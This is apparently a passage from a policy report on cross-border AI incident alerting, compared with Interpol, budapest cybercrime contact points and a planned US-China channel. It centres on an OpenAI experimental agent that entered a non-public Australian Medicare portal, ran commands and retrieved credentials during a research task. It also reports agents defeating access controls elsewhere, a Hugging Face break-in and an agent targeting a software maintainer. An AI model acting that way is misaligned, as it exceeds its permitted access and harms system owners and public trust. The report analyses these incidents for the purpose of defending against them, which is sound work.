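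Interpol can reasonably answer that a neutral organization can't accept China as a member and then refuse to meet there. The Standard reported that Urquiza told the delegates neutrality "allows cooperation to continue". No public evidence shows that the venue affected any decision about a notice, but an exile who wants Interpol to delete a Chinese request has little reason to feel reassured. An AI alert body could avoid some of this distrust by always meeting in the same small, neutral country and by capping any one government's share of its budget.

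### Exclusion or restriction

The British committee recommended that the government push for corrective measures and suspensions against systematic abusers. Davies wants Interpol to suspend such countries temporarily and to restore the full measures against Russia.

The best argument for suspending Russia's access is that years of supervision have not stopped the abuse. Moscow got information about Karakulov while it was under supervision. Suspension would stop Russia from both sending questions and receiving answers. It would also penalize abuse, whereas at present a government that sends ten improper requests may have nine rejected and still catch one dissident.

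Suspension would also deprive other countries of a fast way to ask Moscow about a murder suspect or a missing child, and perhaps of new Russian records of stolen passports. Dissidents would be only partly safer, because Russia could still send extradition requests directly to friendly governments.

Russia might also build a rival network. Keith told the committee that Russia and Belarus had met to discuss creating one because Interpol was publishing fewer of their Red Notices. Such a network would probably have no independent reviewers or complaints body. But the two countries' annoyance suggests that Interpol's checks have had some effect.

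Neutrality is a weaker objection to suspending a member's access than it seems. If Interpol had suspended Russia for invading Ukraine, it would have taken a side in a war, and other members could have demanded the same treatment for their own enemies. It could instead suspend any bureau that repeatedly broke the data rules, using the same threshold for all members. That threshold would have to account for both the number and share of improper requests. Keith pointed out that Bahrain sends far fewer notices than Russia, but a larger share of them might be political.

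A common threshold would work only if outsiders could see how each country measured up. Davies proposes that Interpol publish the number of notices each country requests and the percentage Interpol later deletes. He thinks Interpol resists this because it fears that embarrassed countries will stop using the system. Russia's case is relevant to this fear, because the country went on using the system heavily after Interpol publicly announced the measures against it in 2022.

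Restricting a member state's access seems better than excluding it, if the restrictions target the abuse. Interpol could let Russia report stolen passports and answer other countries' questions, but stop it from asking where people are. Interpol should also publish the conditions for ending the restrictions. Otherwise it can quietly relax them once political attention has moved on, and the people at risk won't know to be more careful.

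The case against exclusion is stronger for AI alerts. A hospital in an excluded country might be the first to notice that a widely used AI agent had started breaking into computer systems, and every other country would want to know. Holding its warning for a long review would do more harm than delaying a Russian diffusion. The central office could forward the warning at once, labeled as coming from a sender that had issued false alerts before, and hold back only the sender's requests for information about named people or weaknesses in other countries' systems.

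## An AI incident that crossed a border: OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government website and opened files that were not public. OpenAI is an American company, so the warning had to cross a border, and it took almost twelve weeks to arrive. Documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November show when each office heard about the incident, in some cases to the minute. We can use these times to work out where the delays occurred and how much time Interpol's procedure could have saved.

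### The intrusion

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published figures, but when it had trouble finding them, it discovered a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of the incident.

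The known harm was small. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. But Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

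OpenAI's models had also been active on other Australian government sites, and some of that activity is hard to classify. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public.

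According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried the institute before the Medicare portal. This supports counting near misses as AI incidents, because the failed attempt was the first sign of what the agent would do next. There may have been too little time between the two attempts for a warning to help.

### How the warning reached the Australian government

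All dates in this table are Australian. Most come from the tabled documents, as Information Age reports them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
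| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia find the email |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the reported weakness is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |
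| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

Many reports date the intrusion to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from that date to the email of 10 September. The actual gap was just under 83 days, because the article's count starts from an American date and ends on an Australian one.

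OpenAI found the incident while reviewing earlier training and test runs, after its agents broke into the American AI company Hugging Face in July. It then waited about four weeks before disclosing it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Sydney hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that the response was "not good enough" and said it is better to inform people even with partial information.

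The review covered billions of runs, so some delay is understandable, but the warning was still inaccurate after the extra weeks. The email to Services Australia said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). In its late September statement, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to change the credentials.

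The email went to an address for the public to report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, so nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency also had a security operations centre that operated 24 hours a day, but OpenAI had not written to it.

The email's wording probably didn't help either. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* shows that the email announced "a security vulnerability" before explaining that an OpenAI model had already used it. On 14 September the agency's security chief was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". OpenAI's staff had used AI to draft parts of the email, although people checked and sent the final version, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia.

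OpenAI had contacts in the Australian government. Altman met Marles about three weeks after the company recorded the incident, but they did not discuss it. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. Kwon said staff saw the problem as a technical one and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A list of emergency contacts would therefore have helped only if OpenAI also had a rule about when to use it.

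### The part played by governments and police

The Australian Signals Directorate joined the response five days after the email and helped with the forensic investigation. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have been expected to advise on a misbehaving agent, learned of the incident about nine days after the email. In the meantime, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

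None of these accounts mentions a US agency passing on the warning, or any role for Interpol. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to the company after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. The FBI declined to comment on that break-in (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

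The accounts don't mention a police investigation in Australia either, although by October the government was considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. The warning therefore passed from a company to a government agency without going through either country's police.

### The same case under Interpol's rules

Nobody tried to send this warning through Interpol, so what would have happened can only be inferred from Interpol's rules. The process could have started on 12 August at the earliest, when OpenAI had a record of the incident but Australia did not know about it.

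On that date only the American bureau could realistically have sent an alert. Australia's bureau didn't know about the incident, and neither did Interpol's General Secretariat, which can publish a notice on its own initiative. But OpenAI would first have had to report the incident to a police force such as the FBI, since bureaus don't take reports from the public.

The American bureau belongs to the Justice Department, which also prosecutes computer crime, so by contacting it OpenAI would have been reporting its own possible offence to the department that might charge it. Its lawyers could well have advised it to wait. An AI channel would probably get earlier reports if companies could send them to an office that doesn't prosecute, with limits on how prosecutors could use the reports.

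If the FBI had passed the case on, a direct message from Washington to Canberra would have been best, because OpenAI knew which system was affected. A notice would have told police in 196 countries about a weakness that Services Australia had not yet fixed.

An Orange Notice would have fitted the Medicare case badly, because it requires an imminent threat and the agent had entered the portal almost eight weeks earlier. The weakness was still there and someone else might have found it, but the same is true of thousands of government websites. A Purple Notice would also have fitted badly, because it describes criminals' methods and OpenAI's account involved no criminal.

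The case for an Orange Notice is stronger if the Medicare incident is treated as one of many. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations worldwide, including governments, universities and public bodies, about incidents involving its agents, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor* (2026), a Turkish news report. In August a notice could have warned every country that experimental agents were getting into outside systems and described the traces they left. The FBI would have had to conclude that more intrusions were likely soon, which it could have argued if OpenAI was still training similar models with internet access.

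In Australia the alert would have gone to the Federal Police's Interpol bureau. An officer there would have had to recognize what it meant and call Services Australia or the Signals Directorate. That step can fail. In the al-Araibi case, two urgent emails to the same bureau went to officers who were off duty. A message over I-24/7 would have had a better chance than an email to a public inbox, but it would still have needed a duty officer who knew that a flaw in a statistics portal was urgent.

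The police message would also have contained the inaccurate statement about credentials. Interpol's rules would have required the American bureau to correct it and inform the recipient. The bureau could have done so only if OpenAI told the FBI about the mistake, so an AI channel should require the reporting company to keep updating its report after the first warning.

### Where the 88 days went

The Australian Signals Directorate learned of the intrusion 88 days after it happened, and for most of that time there was no warning to deliver.

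| Stage | Approximate length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days | An earlier decision by OpenAI, or a legal duty to report |
| From the email to its first reader | 1.5 days | An inbox that someone watches at all hours |
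| From the first reader to the Signals Directorate | 4 days | A rule about whom the agency has to tell |

If OpenAI had still waited until 10 September but then used Interpol, the Signals Directorate might have heard on 11 September instead of 15 September, about four days earlier. If the company had gone to the FBI on 12 August, and the police and the two bureaus had taken two days in total, the directorate would have heard about 32 days earlier. Both figures assume that everyone in the chain acted promptly.

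A phone call from OpenAI to the Signals Directorate on 12 August would have saved 34 days and involved no police. The Interpol route therefore has little advantage over direct contact when there is a single victim in a friendly country. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had since alerted the New South Wales government directly to another hack within 48 hours.

The comparison changes when there are many victims. OpenAI had to find the right contact at more than 100 organizations, and it may have chosen other public inboxes that people rarely check. A national office in each country could have done that work. Such offices would also have helped in countries where an AI company has no staff or where the government distrusts messages from American companies. Sending each country a separate message would have kept one victim's weaknesses hidden from the others.

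The biggest time saving in the second scenario comes from OpenAI choosing to report earlier, which Interpol cannot control. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome it. Anthropic said it would already notify the Australian authorities within days. Companies have a reason to sound cooperative at a parliamentary inquiry, but a common rule would also spare them from inventing a standard during an emergency, as Kwon said OpenAI had tried to do.

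An Australian law that covered only incidents affecting Australia would still leave a gap. OpenAI might know that an agent had broken into a system without knowing who owned it. The natural place to report that would be the US government, which would then have to work out which country was affected.

### Incidents that nobody has noticed

Up to 54 of the 88 days passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Interpol's system starts when a bureau has information, and no bureau could have had any during that period. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have found the intrusion by itself.

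In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, unlike the Medicare case, the victim disclosed the attack first. OpenAI's agents attacked the company, which hosts AI models for other developers, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. Interpol's procedure would have suited this case better. A victim that sees an unknown intruder can go to the police, who can open a criminal investigation and ask other countries for help. In the Medicare case, the first message already attributed the intrusion to an OpenAI model, so police would have had reason from the start to suspect an accident, which may fall outside Interpol's mandate.

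Even if prosecutors decided the Medicare intrusion was a crime, there might be no suspect. OpenAI says nobody intended it, and a Red Notice needs a person whom a court could try. The urgent work in such a case is to stop the agent, repair the portal and change any exposed credentials. OpenAI's engineers and the agency's technicians have to do that, and a police officer can only put them in touch.

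A warning can still help with unnoticed incidents if it prompts others to search their records. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the OpenAI review that uncovered the Medicare intrusion. It also led Anthropic to examine hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites, and the company says it found none. Interpol's notices go to police, who hold none of these records. An AI channel could instead send search requests to the governments of countries where developers are based, and each government could require its companies to search and report back.

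But searching old records is expensive. OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 specialized processors to examine some 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A small developer could not afford a similar review, and one that had not kept its logs would have nothing to search.

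Noticing an intrusion takes less work while it is happening. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity on the Medicare portal and alerted staff to review it urgently. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, although the quick warning to New South Wales is some evidence for it. If the monitoring works, the first warning about a similar incident could be ready within minutes, and the 36 hours that the email sat unread would become one of the longest delays.

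## Alert channels for AI: what exists, what is proposed, and how they compare with Interpol

On 25 September 2026, the day after Australia's prime minister made the Medicare intrusion public, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. The announcement came at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The plan is probably the closest thing yet to an AI alert channel between rivals, but neither government has published rules for it.

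### What the two governments agreed

The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Each announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text calls these AI incidents, but the American text uses SI, short for "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

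According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two texts probably cover the same incidents, because the White House uses SI as another name for AI. But many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than people. An official who understood the word that way might think the channel didn't cover an incident involving an ordinary agent in a statistics portal.

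The dialogue had already begun when the leaders met. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying the first session took place during that month's trade talks. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

The AI talks therefore depend on the trade relationship. The two countries had extended their trade truce only two months past 10 November, and if the trade talks broke down, either side might cancel the AI sessions as well. Interpol's bureaus are less exposed to this risk because police run them and have their own reasons to keep them open.

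The announcement left most practical questions open. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

### What has happened since

Bessent gave more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. He described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. A week after the speech, there was no public statement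 about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military operations that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems (volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report).

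*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had promised the dialogue's next session by November. United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed the session for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place or what it decided, and neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. In the same article, the China specialist Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the US official on the channel might learn of an incident from the news.

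### Which incidents should cross a border

The two governments will also have to agree on a threshold. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a set of eight criteria tested on ten incidents. An official would work through the criteria in order and reach one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

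| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is this? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal a model's weights? Did the developer lose control of it? | If any of these happened, escalate at once |
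| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognized kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Severe harm can lead to escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? | With severe harm, escalate; without it, an alert may be enough |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Strengthens the case for escalation |
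| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries? | If so, alert |

A case must meet the first two criteria to be considered. Gomez and colleagues propose no new exclusions under the second, but they accept those in existing law, which often excludes military uses.

The immediate triggers don't require proof of harm. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer may notice the theft but be unable to see what the thief does next. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that waiting for confirmed harm could mean acting only after it had become severe and irreversible.

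This part of the scheme follows the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. The fourth criterion draws on DORA, the European Union's rules on digital failures in the financial sector, which require banks to add up incidents with the same cause.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors and left out intent, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. The health regulations also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Interpol has to consider intent because its mandate covers crime. The criteria from Gomez and colleagues would suit an incident like the Medicare intrusion better than Interpol's, since nobody would need to identify a criminal before sending a warning.

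### How the criteria fared on ten incidents

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
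| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets; a school shooting after OpenAI allegedly failed to report the attacker's violent conversations |

The scheme worked best when an incident had a clear beginning, serious harm and an obvious link to AI. The espionage campaign, which targeted critical infrastructure in several countries, triggered escalation immediately. The result for the exposed database was also sensible. Researchers had opened it in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use to log in to other services. The actual harm was low, but someone else could have used the tokens to cause much more, so the incident triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion.

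Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to score. At the peak of the deepfake incident, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualized images an hour without the subjects' consent. Gomez and colleagues rated a single image at level 2 or 3, and treated the incident as severe only after grouping the images. But under the scale's exact descriptions, neither this incident nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category. They escalated both anyway, so the results depended partly on their judgement that the total harm was severe.

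The case of the AI agent that targeted the software maintainer is also hard to classify. The paper puts it under "loss of control", and loss of developer control is an immediate trigger, but the result was only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it was hard to tell whether anyone had lost control. An official on night duty would often have the same problem.

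The scheme discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation is reasonable months later, but on the first night it could mean discarding a real warning. The first criterion allows for degrees of confidence, and an alert channel should use them to forward a serious but uncertain report, marked as uncertain.

Ten incidents are too few to measure how often the criteria give the right answer, and the team that designed the criteria also chose and judged the incidents. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They suggest exercises with officials and companies, which would be a better test.

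The Medicare intrusion was not among the ten. It would pass both filters, but the next step is debatable. OpenAI's agent entered a system nobody had told it to enter, which could count as a loss of control, although OpenAI could still have switched it off. If it did not count, the harm would be too low for escalation, but the near-miss criterion would probably lead to an alert because OpenAI's agents had been involved in incidents at more than 100 organizations. Either result would have justified telling other countries.

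### Getting companies to report within a day

For most kinds of AI incident, the developer sees the first signs and has the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for compulsory reporting.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

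The law would have been little help to Services Australia. The intrusion put nobody in immediate physical danger, so the 24-hour duty would probably not have applied, and an authority in California does not have to warn a foreign government. More broadly, Gomez and colleagues find that, with few exceptions, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. SB 53's thresholds for the largest disasters are also very high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage.

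DORA uses lower thresholds that are easier to measure, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches at least two EU countries. An AI law could similarly require a developer to file a report within 24 hours of having reason to believe that its agent has entered an outside system without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 13 August, four weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

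The wording "has reason to believe" matters because a deadline that begins only after a company has confirmed all the facts gives it a reason to keep investigating. Starting the deadline earlier would also produce many minor reports, and the receiving office would need staff to sort them. That extra work seems acceptable because the office could discard a trivial report in minutes but couldn't act on a report it never received.

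### The contact points for cybercrime

Police and prosecutors already have a simpler arrangement than Interpol's for computer crime. The Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, links about 80 countries. Article 35 requires each country to name a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The contact point must have trained and equipped staff and be able to reach its counterparts quickly.

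The contact points give each other technical advice, help to preserve computer data, collect evidence, provide legal information and locate suspects. If national law doesn't allow a contact point to do one of these things itself, it must help arrange it. The two countries deal with each other directly, without a central office, and nobody publishes alerts to the whole membership.

Preserving data is probably the most useful of these functions for AI. Suppose a hospital in Portugal finds an intruder in its network that seems to be an AI agent run from the United States. The Portuguese contact point could ask its American counterpart to stop the company that holds the agent's logs from deleting them. Under Article 29, the logs must be preserved for at least 60 days, which gives Portugal time to formally request their contents.

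But this network shares two of Interpol's limitations. It exists for criminal investigations and electronic evidence, so an accident with no suspected crime doesn't clearly qualify. Its contact points are often in police forces or justice ministries, and a company may hesitate to report its own agent to prosecutors.

China and Russia are not parties to the Budapest Convention, but both have signed a newer United Nations cybercrime treaty that provides for a similar network. That treaty, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, could eventually give more rival states a direct channel for computer crime, though not for accidents.

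### How the channels compare with Interpol

No published proposal seems to model AI alerts on Interpol. Gomez and colleagues draw on health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety instead. The comparison below is therefore this report's own, based on each system's rules where they are public.

| | Interpol notices | Budapest contact points | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may send | National bureaus, approved international bodies and the General Secretariat | The contact point of any member country | Either government; the office is not public |
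| Who must answer | Nobody has to act on a notice, but police who find a wanted person must report it | The other country's contact point has to help, within its national law | Not public |
| When someone checks an alert | Before other countries can see it for Red Notices; afterwards for most other colours | On arrival, by the country that receives the request | Not public |
| What is excluded | Political, military, religious and racial matters, and matters outside Interpol's police mandate | Matters unrelated to crime or electronic evidence; a country can also refuse to preserve data for a political offence or to protect its security | No published exclusions |
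| How it is withdrawn | Interpol cancels the notice and asks all members to delete it | The sender tells the recipient; there is no central alert to cancel | Not public |
| What misuse costs | Closer supervision or loss of access, at Interpol's discretion | The treaty sets no specific penalty, but others may trust the sender less | No published penalty |
| Who is covered | 196 countries | About 80 countries, without China and Russia | Two countries |

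The table omits the escalation criteria because people could use them to decide what to send through any of these channels. It also omits California's 24-hour rule because that rule covers only reporting from a company to an authority in its own country.

The Budapest network is the better model for an incident with one known victim, because the sender needs to reach only one competent person. Interpol's design is more useful when many countries need the same warning or when a false alert has to be withdrawn everywhere. The US-China channel could be faster than either, but a warning sent through it would reach a hospital in Portugal only if one of the two governments passed it on.

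### Military emergencies

A channel that adopted Interpol's Article 3 would exclude anything military. Yet some of the most dangerous AI failures could happen in armed forces, for example if a system that analyses radar data reported an attack that wasn't happening. Gomez and colleagues' second filter has the same effect. It excluded the Israeli targeting case regardless of the harm, and it could exclude a military accident that was about to start a war.

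The best reply is that armed forces should have their own line. Few governments would join a civilian channel that expected them to explain faults in their weapons, and its duty officers couldn't stop a missile launch. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

The United States and China already have some military contacts. Defence officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. It is unclear whether either meeting covered AI. A planned memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly.

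The reply is convincing for a failure inside a weapon system, if the military line works. It is less convincing when nobody knows yet whether an incident is military, so the civilian channel should still carry the first technical warning. Its staff should have a direct number for the military line and permission to use it without asking a minister first. Most pairs of rivals have no military line, so strictly excluding military incidents from the civilian channel would leave them with a serious gap.

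### The cost of checking

Interpol's review protects people from wrongful arrest, but a similar review would delay an AI warning. If an agent tried to enter another hospital's computer systems every ten minutes, it could try six more hospitals during a one-hour review. Gomez and colleagues' criteria could also be slow to apply, because an official may have to compare an incident with earlier ones and judge whether the damage is reversible.

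The best reply is to check most warnings after sending them, as Interpol does with Orange Notices. Only requests to shut down a service would have to be checked first, and even those could go out at once if the agent was still causing damage and nobody could reach its operator. The immediate triggers would also help, since an official could send a warning about stolen weights without assessing the harm.

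An urgent warning still needs a check, because a faster channel would only have delivered OpenAI's mistake about the Medicare credentials sooner. The most useful check is often a single phone call to the company that seems responsible, which can say whether it recognizes the activity. Triolo suggests that the US-China channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Those staff could call the company while the first warning was already on its way.

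### False alarms between rivals

A government could also use an alert against a competitor. It might claim that a rival's newest model had escaped and demand that the rival stop running it, or ask for technical records on the pretext of helping to contain the incident. The United States and China have obvious motives to do this. On 20 November, Bessent described American labs' technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese official would have reason to suspect the purpose of an American warning about one of those models.

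Bessent's description of the channel suggests a partial safeguard against deliberate false alarms. If each side sends warnings only about its own models, a false alarm mostly embarrasses the sender, so it would be a poor way to attack a rival. A government could still invent an accident to see how the other side reacted or which systems it rushed to protect.

Self-reporting also fails if the country responsible stays silent or doesn't know about the incident, so victims need a way to ask about an agent they can't identify. The channel could allow a short question giving the time of the intrusion and the network addresses involved. The other country would say only whether one of its companies recognized the activity, whether the agent had stopped and what the victim should block. It wouldn't need to share the model's weights, training methods or complete logs.

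The answers could still reveal, for example, which companies a government monitors closely. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but says whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Limiting the replies would therefore make the channel less informative but more likely to last.

Penalties for abuse are harder to design. Interpol can restrict one bureau that abuses its systems while the rest keep working together, but in a channel with two members, cutting off the abuser would close the channel. The main harm from a false alarm would be that the other country might ignore the next alert, which would hurt both countries if that alert were real. A channel with many members could copy Interpol's restrictions, which is a good reason to add other countries later.

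### No common idea of an AI emergency

Officials don't yet agree on what an AI emergency is in the way that police officers from Oslo and Bangkok broadly agree on what a kidnapping is, even though their laws differ. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that definitions of an AI incident vary widely across laws and databases. They differ on whether near misses count and whether actual harm is necessary.

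The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for an alert. Triolo thought an alert was likely when an AI agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

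However, Interpol's members agree less than this comparison suggests. They have argued for decades about which acts are political, and some jail people for what others consider legal business or protest. The system works because members agreed on practical conditions, such as a minimum sentence, without settling what justice requires. States could likewise start with a short list of AI incidents that they would always report. They did this with a few diseases under the health regulations, without first having to agree on the causes of every outbreak.

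Stolen model weights and unauthorized entry by an AI agent would be good candidates for the list because technicians can often confirm them from logs. "Loss of control" is a worse candidate until someone defines it more precisely, as the case of the software maintainer shows. Even a short list would be politically difficult. Each country would have to admit failures by its own companies, and Trump wrote on social media before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

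Before they agree on any list, American and Chinese officials could find out how much their judgments differ. Each side could separately classify the same ten past incidents as "escalate", "alert" or "discard" and then compare the results. Neither would have to reveal a secret, and their disagreements would show which definitions to work on first.
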